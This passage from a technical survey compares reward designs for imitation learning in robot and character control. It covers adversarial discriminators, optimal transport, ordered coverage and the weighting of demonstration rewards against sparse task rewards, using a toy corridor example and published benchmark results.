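The ratio p/q is informative only where both densities are above zero. Suppose the demonstrator always stays in cell 4 of the corridor and the agent always stays in cell 0. A perfect discriminator gives D = 1 in cell 4 and D = 0 in cell 0, so the agent's reward, −log(1 − D), is always zero. If the agent moves to cell 3, the distributions still don't overlap, so the reward stays at zero and the sum of the two divergences stays at its maximum, log 4. A reward based on distance to the demonstration would increase with each cell the agent moved toward cell 4.

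For a robot with continuous joint angles, this is the normal situation. Two walks never pass through exactly the same angles, so a large enough network can separate the recordings from even an excellent imitation. Training therefore relies on discriminators that change gradually from one state to the next. Let x be the agent's cell and

D = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(x − 2)))

where k sets how steep the boundary is. With k = 1, moving from cell 0 to cell 1 raises −log(1 − D) from 0.13 to 0.31, which an agent can learn from. With k = 10, the same move raises it by 0.00005. The reward log D would still rise from −20 to −10, so it keeps a signal where −log(1 − D) loses it, but only as long as the boundary has some slope.

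A gradient penalty is a common way to keep the discriminator's boundary gradual. It subtracts a term from the discriminator's objective, and that term grows with the slope of the discriminator's output. Orsini and colleagues compared this penalty with six other ways of regularizing the discriminator. Dropout and weight decay, which are standard in supervised learning, often worked as well as methods designed for adversarial training. The easier tasks needed no explicit regularization, but the humanoid and harder tasks did. The best learning rate for the discriminator could be 100 to 300 times lower than the agent's.

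### The same steps in a different order

A discriminator that receives single steps can't detect their order. In the corridor, Demonstration and Reversed contain the same cells and moves equally often. If all steps are weighted equally, D is therefore 0.5 for every cell and every move, and an agent that arrives at the box without the key counts as a perfect imitator.

If the discriminator receives the moves as well as the cells, it even ranks the wrong walk, Reversed, above Late, which opens the box. Late includes one step of standing still, which the demonstrator never does, so the discriminator can distinguish Late from Demonstration. Reversed still matches Demonstration perfectly.

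Discounting helps slightly because it gives early steps more weight. The demonstrator's first move is from cell 2 to cell 1, while Reversed makes that move only after four others, so with γ = 0.9 the best D for it is 1/(1 + 0.9⁴), or 0.60. The signal is weak, and discriminator-actor-critic wouldn't have it, because it draws its training data from stored steps without discounting them.

Recording whether the agent has the key solves the problem, because the demonstrator goes to the right of cell 2 only with the key and Reversed goes there only without it. D is then 1 for cells 3 and 4 with the key and 0 for the same cells without it.

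### Human demonstrations

Most early tests of adversarial imitation used demonstrations from trained agents. Orsini and colleagues also used recordings of people controlling a simulated hand to open a door and hammer a nail, and the ranking of methods changed. The reward log D − log(1 − D) did best with agents' demonstrations, and −log(1 − D) did best with people's. On the door task, the agent learned better from the human recordings when the discriminator was not given the actions. They conclude that artificial demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones, so a method that does best on the usual tests may do badly on real recordings.

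The study also tested Ho and Ermon's suggestion that starting from a cloned policy would make GAIL learn much faster. The gain was very small in most tasks. The cloned policy deteriorated quickly at first, because the discriminator training it was still random. Scaling the agent's inputs often mattered more than the choice of reward or learning algorithm, and could help or harm depending on the task. Comparisons between adversarial methods are therefore hard to interpret unless they control for such details. The findings date from 2021 and come from ten small control tasks, so they are more useful for deciding what to check than for ranking current methods.

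### A reward that works after the environment changes

*Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) introduced AIRL, which aims to recover a "disentangled" reward that remains useful when the environment's dynamics change. *ARM-IRL* (2025), a later application, defines a learned reward as disentangled if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics being considered.

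AIRL builds the reward into the discriminator. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes it as

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)), with f = g(s, a) + γh(s′) − h(s)

where π is the agent's current policy, s′ is the next state, and g and h are two learned functions. Substituting this D into log D − log(1 − D) gives the reward f − log π(a | s).

When the agent matches the demonstrator, D is 0.5, so exp(f) = π and f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's policy. The example of swapping the key and the box showed that log π fails as a reward after such a change. AIRL therefore keeps only g and drops the terms with h, which have the form of potential-based shaping and can absorb the part of f that depends on the old dynamics.

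This works only if g can't represent that part itself. If g may depend on the action, then g = log π with h = 0 fits perfectly, which is no improvement. AIRL therefore restricts g to depend on the state alone. Two rewards that explain the same policy differ by c(s) − γE[c(s′)] for some function c. If neither reward may depend on the action, E[c(s′)] must be the same for every action. From cell 2 of the corridor, the agent can go to cell 1, 2 or 3, so c must be equal in all three. Repeating the argument for the other cells shows that c is constant everywhere, so the two rewards differ only by a constant.

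This argument requires the true reward to depend on the state alone. The corridor's task reward doesn't, because the agent receives it for the move that opens the box but not for any later step with the box open. The actions also have to lead to sufficiently different states, or c can vary. If chance affects the next state, h(s′) varies with that state but log π(a | s) doesn't, so the equation for f may have no exact solution.

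*Learning Robust Rewards* reports that AIRL's rewards transferred well to changed environments and that GAIL does not recover a reward function. Orsini and colleagues found that building log π into the discriminator, as AIRL does, significantly reduced performance. The two results are compatible because Orsini and colleagues measured imitation in the original environment. For someone who only wants to copy behaviour in one fixed environment, AIRL's discriminator seems to reduce performance without providing a benefit.

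### Constant rewards of 1 and 0

*SQIL* (2019) removes the discriminator. As Mu and Su describe it, the algorithm adds the demonstrations to the agent's stored experience with a reward of 1 for every step, and stores the agent's own steps with a reward of 0. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains on both. The method needs demonstrations that include actions and a learning algorithm that can use other agents' experience.

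The agent can learn even though its own steps always get a reward of 0, because the algorithm estimates the value of an action from all similar stored steps, including the demonstrator's. If a training batch contains equal numbers of demonstrated and own steps, the average reward for a pair of state and action is p/(p + q), which is also the output of the ideal discriminator. For p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, three out of four matching steps in the mixture carry a reward of 1, so the average is 0.75. An agent that has strayed from the demonstrations can also learn to return, because the way back leads to states with higher value.

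*SQIL* derives the method differently, as behaviour cloning with a penalty that takes account of where actions lead. It reports better results than both cloning and GAIL but does not establish whether the agent's occupancy measure matches the demonstrator's, even with unlimited demonstrations. The average reward is never negative, so without special treatment of the end of an episode, the method has the same bias as −log(1 − D). In the task with A, B and the goal, the detour would earn 1.64 and the direct route 1.16.

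### Adversarial motion priors

*AMP* (adversarial motion priors, 2021) replaced the hand-designed pose distance of trackers such as DeepMimic with a discriminator that compares short sequences of the character's states with sequences from a collection of motion clips. The discriminator doesn't need actions or a rule for choosing which frame to imitate, and the clips don't need to be labeled or cut into segments.

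The character can therefore switch between walking, turning and running as a task requires, as long as each short stretch of movement resembles something in the collection. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) reports that adversarial training tends to give smoother transitions than methods that switch between numbered clips. But because the character can choose which motions to imitate, these priors may cover only part of a large collection, which researchers call mode collapse. Later methods reduce this problem by giving both the policy and the discriminator a label for the kind of motion, so a collapse can only affect the variety within a kind.

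An adversarial motion prior is unsuitable when the character has to reproduce one particular performance, because the prior does not reward performing the parts of a clip in the recorded order or at the recorded times.

### Learning the weights of the tracking errors

Zhang, Bashkirov and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Based Motion Imitation with Adversarial Differential Discriminators*, combine a synchronised clip with a learned reward. Their method, ADD, keeps DeepMimic's clock matching but collects all the errors at a given moment in one long vector

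Δ = φ(ŝ) − φ(s)

where φ extracts positions, rotations and velocities. Instead of combining these errors with fixed weights, ADD gives the whole vector to a discriminator and uses the reward −log(1 − D(Δ)).

The discriminator has one positive example, the zero vector, which stands for perfect tracking. Its negative examples are the errors the agent makes. As the agent gets better at one aspect of the motion, the discriminator can recognise the agent's data most easily by the errors that remain in other aspects, so the reward puts more weight on those errors. Zhang and colleagues checked this on a simple curve-fitting problem, where the discriminator shifted its weight from the smooth part of the curve to the rapidly oscillating part as the fit improved.

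Saturation is a serious risk when there is only one positive example. The discriminator could output 1 for an error of exactly zero and 0 for every other error, which would give the agent no information about which errors are smaller. ADD therefore applies a gradient penalty at the agent's own errors, because the reward must have a slope there for the policy to improve. Earlier methods such as AMP apply the penalty only at the demonstrator's data. In tests, applying it there led to less accurate tracking and slower learning, and training without any penalty often failed.

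The table gives the average position error in centimetres for a simulated humanoid. Each figure is the mean of five training runs, except those for the LaFAN1 collection, which come from one run per method.

| Motion | AMP | DeepMimic | ADD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 13.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Run | 16.3 | 1.3 | 16.5 |
| Cartwheel | 7.6 | 14.4 | 1.7 |
| Backflip | 26.7 | 11.1 | 6.2 |
| Sideflip | 38.7 | 13.8 | 14.5 |
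| Roll | 14.1 | 11.5 | 15.2 |
| Vault over boxes | 21.4 | 22.3 | 3.0 |
| Climb | 18.5 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| DanceDB, 47 minutes of dance | 29.9 | 4.5 | 4.4 |
| LaFAN1, 91 minutes of mixed motion | 43.8 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

AMP's errors are large because it isn't trained to follow the clip's timing, so they are a poor measure of how natural its motion looks. ADD had a lower position error than DeepMimic on nine of the 15 motions and collections tested and a higher one on five, and they tied on walking. On the large collections, the difference in position error is negligible. ADD's movements were also smoother, with lower joint velocity errors on 13 of the 15.

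ADD's clearest advantage over DeepMimic is reliability. DeepMimic got stuck in poor solutions in about half the runs for the cartwheel and backflip, and in the vault it tripped over the boxes and then ran on the spot. Zhang and colleagues also tried six settings of DeepMimic's weights and scales on LaFAN1. One learned slowly and tracked badly, and another produced visible jitter. DeepMimic needed new settings for a different robot, whereas ADD needed far fewer changes. On that robot, ADD was more accurate than DeepMimic at kicking and punching but less accurate at walking, where its error was 3.6 cm and DeepMimic's was 1.3 cm.

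The weakness in running and walking probably arises because the character's position on the ground accounts for only three numbers in a long error vector. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the gradient penalty, which keeps the discriminator from collapsing, also keeps it from putting much more weight on those three. A person who sets the weights by hand can raise the weight on position.

Policies trained with ADD also learn the same shortcuts as those trained with other distance rewards. In the sideflip, the character learned to stand on the ground without flipping, and in the roll it lay down and got up again. The comparison did not end episodes when the pose strayed too far from the clip, because AMP has no synchronised clip to compare with. Ending episodes this way usually prevents these failures, so both ADD and DeepMimic might do better in practice than they did here.

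Learned weights don't correct a bad correspondence rule either. With clock matching in the corridor, Late is one cell off at eight steps and Catch-up is one cell off at only two, so any discriminator whose output is highest at zero error still scores Catch-up higher.

Zhang and colleagues describe ADD as free of manual reward engineering, but a person still chooses the features in φ and the strength of the gradient penalty, which was ten times lower for climbing than for the other motions. When the character also had to walk or run at a commanded speed, the researchers multiplied the errors in speed and direction by 50 and included them in the vector. With that factor, ADD was better than DeepMimic at both following the commanded velocity and tracking the motion. For walking, its velocity error was 0.27 metres per second against 0.41, and its tracking error was 2.4 cm against 3.4 cm. Learning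 the reward also makes training longer than with DeepMimic. A single clip took about 9 hours to learn on one graphics processor, compared with 6.5 for DeepMimic and 12 for AMP.

### Adversarial rewards in 2026

Researchers have since built on both designs. *ADP* (2026) trains humanoid robots to walk, using a discriminator that compares windows of several time steps with reference windows. Windows can restore some information about order. In the corridor, a window of three cells can distinguish Demonstration from Reversed at one point, because the demonstrator crosses cell 2 from left to right and Reversed crosses it from right to left.

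*ADP* also trains its discriminator to output +1 for the reference and −1 for the agent, by minimising squared errors. The reward is

r = c × max[0, 1 − (D − 1)²/4]

where c is a constant. For densities of 0.3 and 0.1, the best output is (0.3 − 0.1)/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.5, and the reward is 0.94c. It always lies between 0 and c, so a discriminator that separates the data too well can't produce extreme values. It can still produce a reward of zero over a wide area, and the method uses a gradient penalty as well.

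*Bundled Contact Gradients* (2026) uses ADD's reward in a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how a small change in an action would change the motion that follows. GAIL has to find out by trial and error which actions raise the reward, but here the algorithm can follow the slope of the reward back through the discriminator and the simulation to the policy, much as an image generator learns from its discriminator. The slope is unreliable when a foot hits the ground, because forces change abruptly then, so the method evaluates the reward on states averaged over a bundle of simulations. The researchers chose ADD because its reward is differentiable and doesn't require them to tune the weight of each tracking error.

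## Can trajectories be matched without an adversary, and does their order matter?

Adversarial rewards stop being informative when the discriminator separates the agent's data from the demonstrator's too well. Optimal transport avoids this failure because it needs no discriminator. It compares two trajectories by calculating how far the agent's states would have to move to match the demonstrator's. The calculation requires only a way to measure the distance between states, and it produces a reward for every step the agent took.

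### From a transport plan to a reward

Dadashi, Hussenot and colleagues (2020), in *Primal Wasserstein Imitation Learning*, explain the calculation with piles of dirt and holes. Each step of the agent's trajectory is a pile of dirt, and each step of the demonstration is a hole. All the piles are the same size, all the holes are the same size, and there is just enough dirt to fill the holes. The problem is to fill every hole with as little carrying as possible.

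Suppose the agent's trajectory has T steps and the demonstration has T′. The cost matrix C holds the distance Cᵢⱼ between the agent's state i and the demonstrated state j. A coupling μ specifies how much mass μᵢⱼ moves from i to j, subject to fixed totals, the marginals:

Σⱼ μᵢⱼ = 1/T for every i, and Σᵢ μᵢⱼ = 1/T′ for every j

The optimal coupling μ* has the lowest total cost, Σ Cᵢⱼ μᵢⱼ, and this lowest cost is the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of states. The reward for step i is that step's share of the cost with the sign flipped:

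rᵢ = −Σⱼ Cᵢⱼ μ*ᵢⱼ

In the corridor, Demonstration, Late and Reversed visit the same cells equally often. Every pile already lies in a hole, so all three walks have a cost of 0. Still has nine piles in cell 2, where the demonstration has only three holes. Of the other six piles, four have to move one cell and two have to move two cells, for a total distance of 8. Each pile has a mass of 1/9, so the cost is 8/9. Catch-up, the walk that turns back just before the key, visits cell 2 once too often and never visits cell 0, so its cost is 2/9.

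Transport therefore penalises idling but not delay, whereas clock matching gave Late and Still the same total distance. The nearest-cell rule gave Still a perfect score because all nine steps could match the same demonstrated state. The marginals rule this out by requiring every demonstrated state to be matched.

Dong, Omori and Ross (2025), in *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations*, give a general formula that covers all these rules:

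r(sᵢ) = −Σⱼ wᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ

The nearest-state rule and clock matching each put all the weight on one demonstrated state, whereas transport weights the demonstrated states by the optimal coupling. A transport reward is thus a distance reward for which the designer still chooses the distance, but an optimisation over the whole trajectory determines which states are matched.

It is also a form of distribution matching, because the Wasserstein distance is one of the metrics in the game between reward and policy. In the corridor, the reward player's function may change by at most 1 from one cell to the next, and a best choice against Still is the distance from cell 2. This function averages 8/9 for the demonstrator and 0 for the agent, and the difference, 8/9, equals the transport cost. The largest possible difference always equals the lowest transport cost, because finding the best function and finding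 the lowest-cost plan are the dual and primal forms of the same problem. An adversarial method can train a network to approximate the function, while a transport method calculates the plan.

The cost also falls steadily as the agent's distribution gets closer to the demonstrator's, even when the two don't overlap. If the demonstrator always stays in cell 4, an agent that stays in cell 1 instead of cell 0 lowers its cost from 4 to 3. A perfect discriminator would not reward that improvement.

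A coupling between two trajectories of 1,000 steps has a million entries, and finding the best one exactly is slow. Most methods therefore subtract ε times the coupling's entropy from the cost, which favours spreading the mass out. Sinkhorn's algorithm can then find the solution quickly by starting with the matrix exp(−C/ε) and rescaling the rows and columns in turn until the marginals are right. However, the entropy term blurs the coupling. Suppose both trajectories visit cells 0 and 1 once each. With ε = 1, 27 per cent of the mass goes to the wrong cell, so a perfect match has a cost of 0.27. With ε = 0.1, the cost is only 0.00005.

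### Learning online, offline and from a cloned policy

The optimal coupling depends on the whole trajectory, so it can be computed only when the episode ends. Dadashi and colleagues' method, PWIL, instead gives a reward at each step by matching that step to the nearest demonstration steps that are not yet fully matched. This greedy plan satisfies the marginals, but its total distance may be larger than the optimal plan's, so PWIL minimises an upper bound on the Wasserstein distance. In an example with three steps, the total distance is 7 for the greedy plan and 5 for the optimal plan.

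For Still, the greedy plan gives distances of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2. Standing in cell 2 has a distance of 0 until the agent has used up the demonstrator's three visits there. The reward therefore depends on the agent's history, but the rule for computing it is fixed before training begins.

Dadashi and colleagues used an exponential to convert the cost into a reward and tested PWIL on six simulated control tasks. PWIL's final score was higher than that of discriminator-actor-critic, an adversarial method, on four tasks, similar on one and lower on one. PWIL was the first method to make the simulated humanoid run, rather than just stand, after a single demonstration. Discriminator-actor-critic did badly on the humanoid even after an exhaustive search of its settings, but it learned three of the other tasks with less practice than PWIL.

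*Optimal Transport for Offline Imitation Learning* (Luo, Jiang et al., 2023) applies optimal transport to offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns from a fixed collection of recorded trajectories without acting in the environment. The method, OTR, labels every recorded step with a transport reward before training, so that any offline algorithm can then use the data. If there are several demonstrations, OTR compares a trajectory with each one separately and keeps the rewards from the comparison that gives the highest return. Labelling a million steps takes about a minute, compared with 20 minutes for training.

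*Watch and Match* (Haldar, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) combines transport rewards with behaviour cloning in a method called regularised optimal transport (ROT). ROT starts from a cloned policy and improves it by reinforcement learning. On its own, reinforcement learning tends to destroy what the policy learned from cloning, because the early value estimates are poor, so ROT also penalises the policy for deviating from the demonstrated actions. The weight of the penalty is the share of stored states in which the cloned policy's action has a higher estimated value than the current policy's, so the penalty fades as the current policy improves on the clone.

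On 14 tasks with a real robot arm, with one demonstration and one hour of practice per task, ROT succeeded in 90.1 per cent of attempts and cloning in 36.1 per cent. An adversarial method with the same cloned starting point and the same penalty succeeded in 14.6 per cent, so it did worse after an hour of practice than the clone it started from. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to slow learning at the start. The result favours transport when practice time is limited, but it doesn't show which method would be better after a day of practice.

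*SR-Reward* (Azad, Padar and colleagues, 2025) derives a reward without an adversary or transport. It trains a network on the demonstrations to estimate which features the demonstrator will encounter after each state and action. The reward is the size of this estimate. It decreases with distance from the demonstrated data and doesn't depend on the agent's current policy.

### Rewards that ignore order

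Reversed has a transport cost of 0 although it never opens the box. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an even shorter example. The demonstrator waits for one step in the first state and then moves to the second. An agent that moves to the second state immediately and then returns gets the same total reward, because both trajectories contain the first state twice and the second state once.

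The same step can also earn different rewards in different trajectories. In both Late and Still, the agent starts by staying in cell 2. This step's cost is 0 in Late. In Still, a slightly regularised plan spreads the total cost evenly, so the step's cost is 8/81, or about 0.1. The difference comes entirely from what the agent does later. A learning algorithm that estimates an action's value from stored experience therefore receives conflicting information about that value.

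Zhu and colleagues note that the calculation can account for order through the objects being matched, the cost or the permitted couplings. Changing the objects would be enough in the corridor, where adding the key to the recorded state separates Reversed from Demonstration, as it does for a discriminator. But the designer has to know which part of the history matters and be able to record it. Alternatively, the comparison itself can take the order of the recording into account.

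### Stretching time or limiting the delay

Dynamic time warping, a technique from 1970s speech recognition, aligns two sequences by stretching either one. It pairs the first state of one sequence with the first state of the other, and the last with the last. In between, the pairing can stay on a state in one sequence while it advances in the other, but it can't move backward in either. It has no fixed marginals, so any number of the agent's steps can share one demonstrated state.

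Late is now at distance 1 from the demonstration, because it ends in cell 3 and the demonstration ends in cell 2. Reversed is at distance 8, the same as Still. But Catch-up is also at a distance of only 1, because the demonstrator's visit to the key in cell 0 is paired with one of the agent's steps in cell 1 and everything else matches perfectly.

Unlimited stretching also penalizes stalling only lightly. Suppose the agent fetches the key at step 3 and waits there until step 5, which leaves just enough time to reach the box at step 9. This walk's distance from the demonstration is 3, because its last cell must also be paired with the demonstrator's walk back to cell 2. If the agent instead turns round in cell 3 and leaves the box locked, the distance is only 1. Huey and colleagues give an example in which an agent that gets stuck at the second subgoal earns as much reward as one that completes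 all of them. An agent in training could therefore learn to stay at an early subgoal until the last few frames.

Fu and colleagues' method, TemporalOT, keeps the marginals but allows the agent's step i to match demonstrated step j only if i and j are at most a set number of steps apart. It also changes the cost. Instead of comparing single states, it averages the distances over a few consecutive pairs:

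ĉᵢⱼ = (Cᵢⱼ + Cᵢ₊₁,ⱼ₊₁ + … + Cᵢ₊ₖ₋₁,ⱼ₊ₖ₋₁) / k

where k is the length of the snippets. This can separate two visits to the same place if the agent continues in different directions.

The table shows the effect of the window alone, without snippets or entropy. It gives total distances in cells, so the transport costs are these numbers divided by nine.

| Walk | Opens the box | Transport, no window | Window of 1 step | Window of 3 steps | Time warping |
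|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Late | Yes | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Catch-up | No | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Still | No | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Reversed | No | 0 | 16 | 8 | 8 |

With a window of three steps, both successful walks rank above the others. With a window of one step, Catch-up ranks above Late, because the window is too narrow to allow for the full delay. With a window of four steps, Reversed again has a cost of 0. The right width depends on how far the agent may fall behind, which the designer may not know before training.

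Fu and colleagues chose the window assuming that the agent moves at about the demonstrator's speed. They tested TemporalOT on nine tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Each task had two video demonstrations, and the goal's position changed between episodes.

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 2.5% |
| GAIfO, an adversarial method that doesn't need actions | 5.2% |
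| Sparse task reward, no demonstrations | 20.8% |
| Transport, discount factor 0.99 | 27.8% |
| Transport, discount factor 0.9 | 35.5% |
| TemporalOT | 61.1% |

The results behind this average varied widely between tasks. TemporalOT succeeded in 98 per cent of attempts at pushing a bottle with a stick, while the agent with the sparse reward never succeeded. The sparse reward did better at turning a door lock, with 86 per cent success compared with 33 per cent for TemporalOT, and was also clearly better for opening a window. Changing only the discount factor changed the result for plain transport by almost eight percentage points, so some of the apparent difference between rewards can come from the learning algorithm's settings.

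### Ordered coverage

The assumption of matched speed fails if the demonstrator pauses or the video skips quickly through a part that is hard for the robot. Widening the window doesn't fully solve this, because the marginals still give every demonstrated frame the same share of the agent's time. In an example from Huey and colleagues, a robot was trained on a video of a door being opened, which speeds up once the gripper has latched onto the handle. With TemporalOT rewards, the robot spread its time evenly over the frames and ran out of steps before it opened the door.

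Their alternative, ORCA (ordered coverage alignment), drops the coupling. It treats each demonstrated frame as a subgoal and asks how well the agent has covered all of them in order. The probability that the agent occupies subgoal j at step t is

P(t, j) = exp(−k × distance between the agent's frame t and demonstrated frame j)

where k sets how strict the match is. The coverage of the first j subgoals by step t is then

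Q(t, j) = max[Q(t − 1, j), Q(t, j − 1) × P(t, j)]

The product means that an agent gets credit for subgoal j only to the extent that it has already covered the earlier ones. The maximum preserves this credit after the agent moves on. If the demonstration has n frames, the reward at step t is

r(t) = Q(t, n − 1) × P(t, n)

The last factor uses the agent's present position, so the agent has to remain at the final subgoal to keep earning the reward.

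In the corridor, multiplying the probabilities amounts to adding the distances by which the agent misses the subgoals when it covers them in the best possible order. Demonstration misses nothing, so its final reward is 1. Late covers everything up to the last frame, which it misses by one cell, so its reward is exp(−k). Reversed can count its trip to the key or its trip to the box, but not both, because it makes them in the wrong order. The missing trip adds 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 cells, so the reward is exp(−4k). The reward for Still is exp(−8k). With k = 1, these four rewards are 1, 0.37, 0.02 and 0.0003.

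However, Catch-up also gets exp(−k), because it misses the key by one cell, just as Late misses the unimportant last frame by one cell. Ordered coverage fixes the order and the timing, but the penalty for missing a subgoal still depends only on the distance from it, however much the task depends on that subgoal. Trimming the video would help here. If it ended when the box opened, Late would get a reward of 1 on reaching the box, while Catch-up's reward would never exceed exp(−k).

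Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten Meta-World tasks with a single video for each. They kept the first fifth of each video at its original speed and made the rest five to ten times faster. The score is the number of steps the agent spends in a successful state divided by the number the expert spends in one, so a fast agent can score above 1.

| Reward | Average score, sped-up videos |
|---|---|
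| Dynamic time warping | 0.01 |
| Transport | 0.04 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 |
| Checkpoints with a distance threshold | 0.16 |
| ORCA without pretraining | 0.49 |
| ORCA | 0.50 |

Huey and colleagues describe the result as a 4.5-fold improvement over TemporalOT, the best of the methods that match single frames. The improvement is about threefold over the simple checkpoint rule, which did better than TemporalOT. ORCA's performance was also uneven, with scores of at least 0.62 on five tasks and at most 0.28 on the other five, including 0.00 for pushing a small object to a target. The standard image features barely capture such a small object, so the distances are noisy.

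In another test, a simulated humanoid had to stay upright and move its arms into a given position. The demonstrations were ten images interpolated between the first and last poses. An unstable body can't follow these at an even pace. ORCA's average return was 43.3, compared with 6.55 for TemporalOT.

ORCA as proposed trains on TemporalOT's rewards for the first half of training, then switches to its own. This is meant to keep the agent from settling for behavior that covers most subgoals well but neglects a few vital ones. In the bottle-and-stick task, an agent trained only on ordered coverage went straight to the bottle and pushed it without the stick. The arm started close enough to the stick to get partial credit for the early subgoals, much as Catch-up does for the key.

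With videos at normal speed, this pretraining raised the average Meta-World score from 0.33 to 0.57. With the sped-up videos, it made almost no difference on average, although it raised the score on the stick task from 0.46 to 1.25 and lowered it on door opening from 1.60 to 0.89. On the humanoid, ORCA did better without pretraining, reaching 62.9, because it didn't spend half its training on a reward that barely works there. Pretraining is therefore most useful when the agent can roughly keep pace with the video, which is also when TemporalOT works best on its own.

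Huey and colleagues mention two other limits. ORCA depends on an image distance that reflects the task, and failed agents often reproduced the general motion without lining up the gripper with the object. ORCA also fails if the video contains a subgoal that the agent's body can't reach.

### Is the transport plan worth computing?

Most of these methods change several things at once, so it is unclear which change produced their results. Dong and colleagues compared four rewards with the same learning algorithms on 32 benchmarks. The first two were OTR's version of plain transport and TemporalOT. The third was the distance to the nearest demonstrated state, ignoring order. The fourth, segment matching, cuts the demonstration into as many consecutive segments as the agent's trajectory has steps and compares step t with the nearest state in segment t. When the two trajectories have the same length,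 this is identical to clock matching.

Twenty-three of the benchmarks are offline datasets from the D4RL collection: nine of simulated walking and running robots, eight of a robot hand and six of a four-legged robot in a maze. For each dataset, Dong and colleagues took the trajectory with the highest true return as the only demonstration and removed the rewards from the data. The table shows total scores, scaled so that 100 per dataset is roughly expert level. IQL, ReBRAC and TD3+BC are offline learning algorithms.

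| Algorithm and datasets | True reward | Nearest state | Segment matching | Transport | TemporalOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, nine locomotion | 709 | 679 | 709 | 662 | 695 |
| IQL, eight hand | 148 | 129 | 134 | 137 | 140 |
| IQL, six maze | 390 | 404 | 384 | 385 | 383 |
| ReBRAC, tuned, nine locomotion | 796 | 758 | 759 | 752 | 759 |
| ReBRAC, default settings, nine locomotion | 796 | 748 | 680 | 729 | 731 |
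| TD3+BC, nine locomotion | 683 | 602 | 599 | 631 | 647 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that closeness to the demonstration is often enough offline. This holds with ReBRAC, where the nearest-state reward does as well as transport without solving an optimisation problem. It is less clear with TD3+BC, a simpler algorithm, where both transport methods score higher. The equal scores for tuned ReBRAC also depend on choosing the best of 25 settings for each reward and dataset, and someone without a task reward could not choose settings this way. With the default settings, segment matching scored 2 on one dataset, where the other rewards scored between 47 and 50.

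The comparison also qualifies OTR's claim that one demonstration consistently matches the true reward. With IQL, transport came close to the true reward in the maze but was 47 points behind on locomotion. With tuned ReBRAC, it was 44 points behind on locomotion and 174 points behind on a group of eight maze and hand datasets, where transport totaled 482 and the true reward 657.

Such a crude reward probably works offline partly because the data already contain useful behaviour and offline algorithms stay close to the recorded actions. The reward therefore only has to favour the better parts of the recordings, and doesn't have to prevent the agent from finding new ways to collect reward without doing the task.

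The choice of distance can matter as much as the choice of matching rule. The main experiments use cosine distance, which compares the directions of two state vectors and ignores their lengths. Dong and colleagues say that performance generally declined with Euclidean distance, but their results are mixed. They compared four rewards on three groups of tasks, and seven of the twelve totals rose after the switch to Euclidean distance. With IQL on locomotion, plain transport improved from 662 to 698 and became the best of the four, while TemporalOT fell from 695 to 660 and became the worst. On these datasets, the advantage of respecting order therefore depends on the distance used.

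The same problem affects the evidence for their theorem. The theorem bounds how much better a policy trained on transport rewards can be than one trained on nearest-state rewards, under assumptions that include a finite, deterministic environment. The bound is small when the two rewards rarely disagree on the data, or when the data are of very low or very high quality. For the low-quality case, Dong and colleagues cite three locomotion datasets on which the nearest-state reward totals 200 and transport 161. With Euclidean distance, both total 189. The theorem also compares the policies by average transport reward, so it doesn't guarantee that they are equally good at the task.

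Order mattered more when there were more demonstrations. Dong and colleagues increased the number from one to 5, 10 and 20, scored each trajectory against every demonstration and kept the best score, as OTR does. With IQL, the average performance of transport and the nearest-state reward fell as demonstrations were added, while TemporalOT and segment matching held steady. Each added demonstration makes a rule that ignores order more likely to find a close match from the wrong phase of the task. More demonstrations also increased computing time. With 20, labelling one of the maze datasets took 48 minutes for transport and 58 for TemporalOT, while training the policy took 20.

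The remaining nine benchmarks are Meta-World tasks in which the agent learns online, with two demonstrations and no other data. The table gives the sum of their success rates, so the maximum is 900.

| Reward | Sum of nine success rates |
|---|---|
| Nearest state | 0 |
| Sparse task reward | 187.6 |
| Transport | 391.9 |
| Segment matching | 413.4 |
| Segment matching, smoothed over time | 439.5 |
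| TemporalOT | 449.6 |

All episodes here have a fixed length, so segment matching is the same as matching by time step. This rule takes almost no computation and, once smoothed, comes within about 2 per cent of TemporalOT's total.

Dong and colleagues also conclude that without temporal constraints an agent makes "little or no learning progress" online. That holds for the nearest-state reward, which never succeeded on any task, but not for transport, which also ignores order entirely yet reached 87 per cent of TemporalOT's total. The corridor suggests why. The nearest-state rule gives Still a perfect score, so an agent can stay where it starts. Transport has to match every demonstrated state, so it penalises Still for the ones it never visits. The nearest-state rule mainly lacks coverage, and adding order to a rule that already has coverage brings a smaller gain.

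That gain is also smaller than Fu and colleagues' results suggest. In their experiments, TemporalOT's average success rate was 26 percentage points higher than plain transport's with the same discount factor. In Dong and colleagues' experiments on the same nine tasks, the difference was 6 points. About three quarters of that difference came from the door lock task and a basketball task, where plain transport's results varied widely between training runs. The two studies used different demonstrations for most tasks, and some of Dong and colleagues' were poor, which may have lowered every method's success rate.

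## How is a demonstration reward combined with a sparse task reward?

When a task reward exists but rarely appears, the agent can learn from it and from a demonstration at the same time. The simplest combination is a weighted sum,

r = r_task + w × r_demo

where w sets how much imitation counts. The danger is that imitation can then pay better than success.

Suppose the corridor agent's motor needs one step to start, so the agent stays in cell 2 for the first move and can't match Demonstration exactly. With clock matching and exp(−d), its best imitation is Catch-up, which turns back before the key and receives an imitation reward of 7.74. The best walk that still opens the box receives 4.34 for imitation and 1 for the task. With an imitation weight of w = 1, Catch-up's total is 7.74 and the successful walk's is 5.34. The successful walk has the higher total only if w is below about 0.29,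 and a designer can't work out that limit without knowing the best successful and unsuccessful walks. The limit is usually lower in longer episodes, because the agent receives the imitation reward at every step but the task reward only once.

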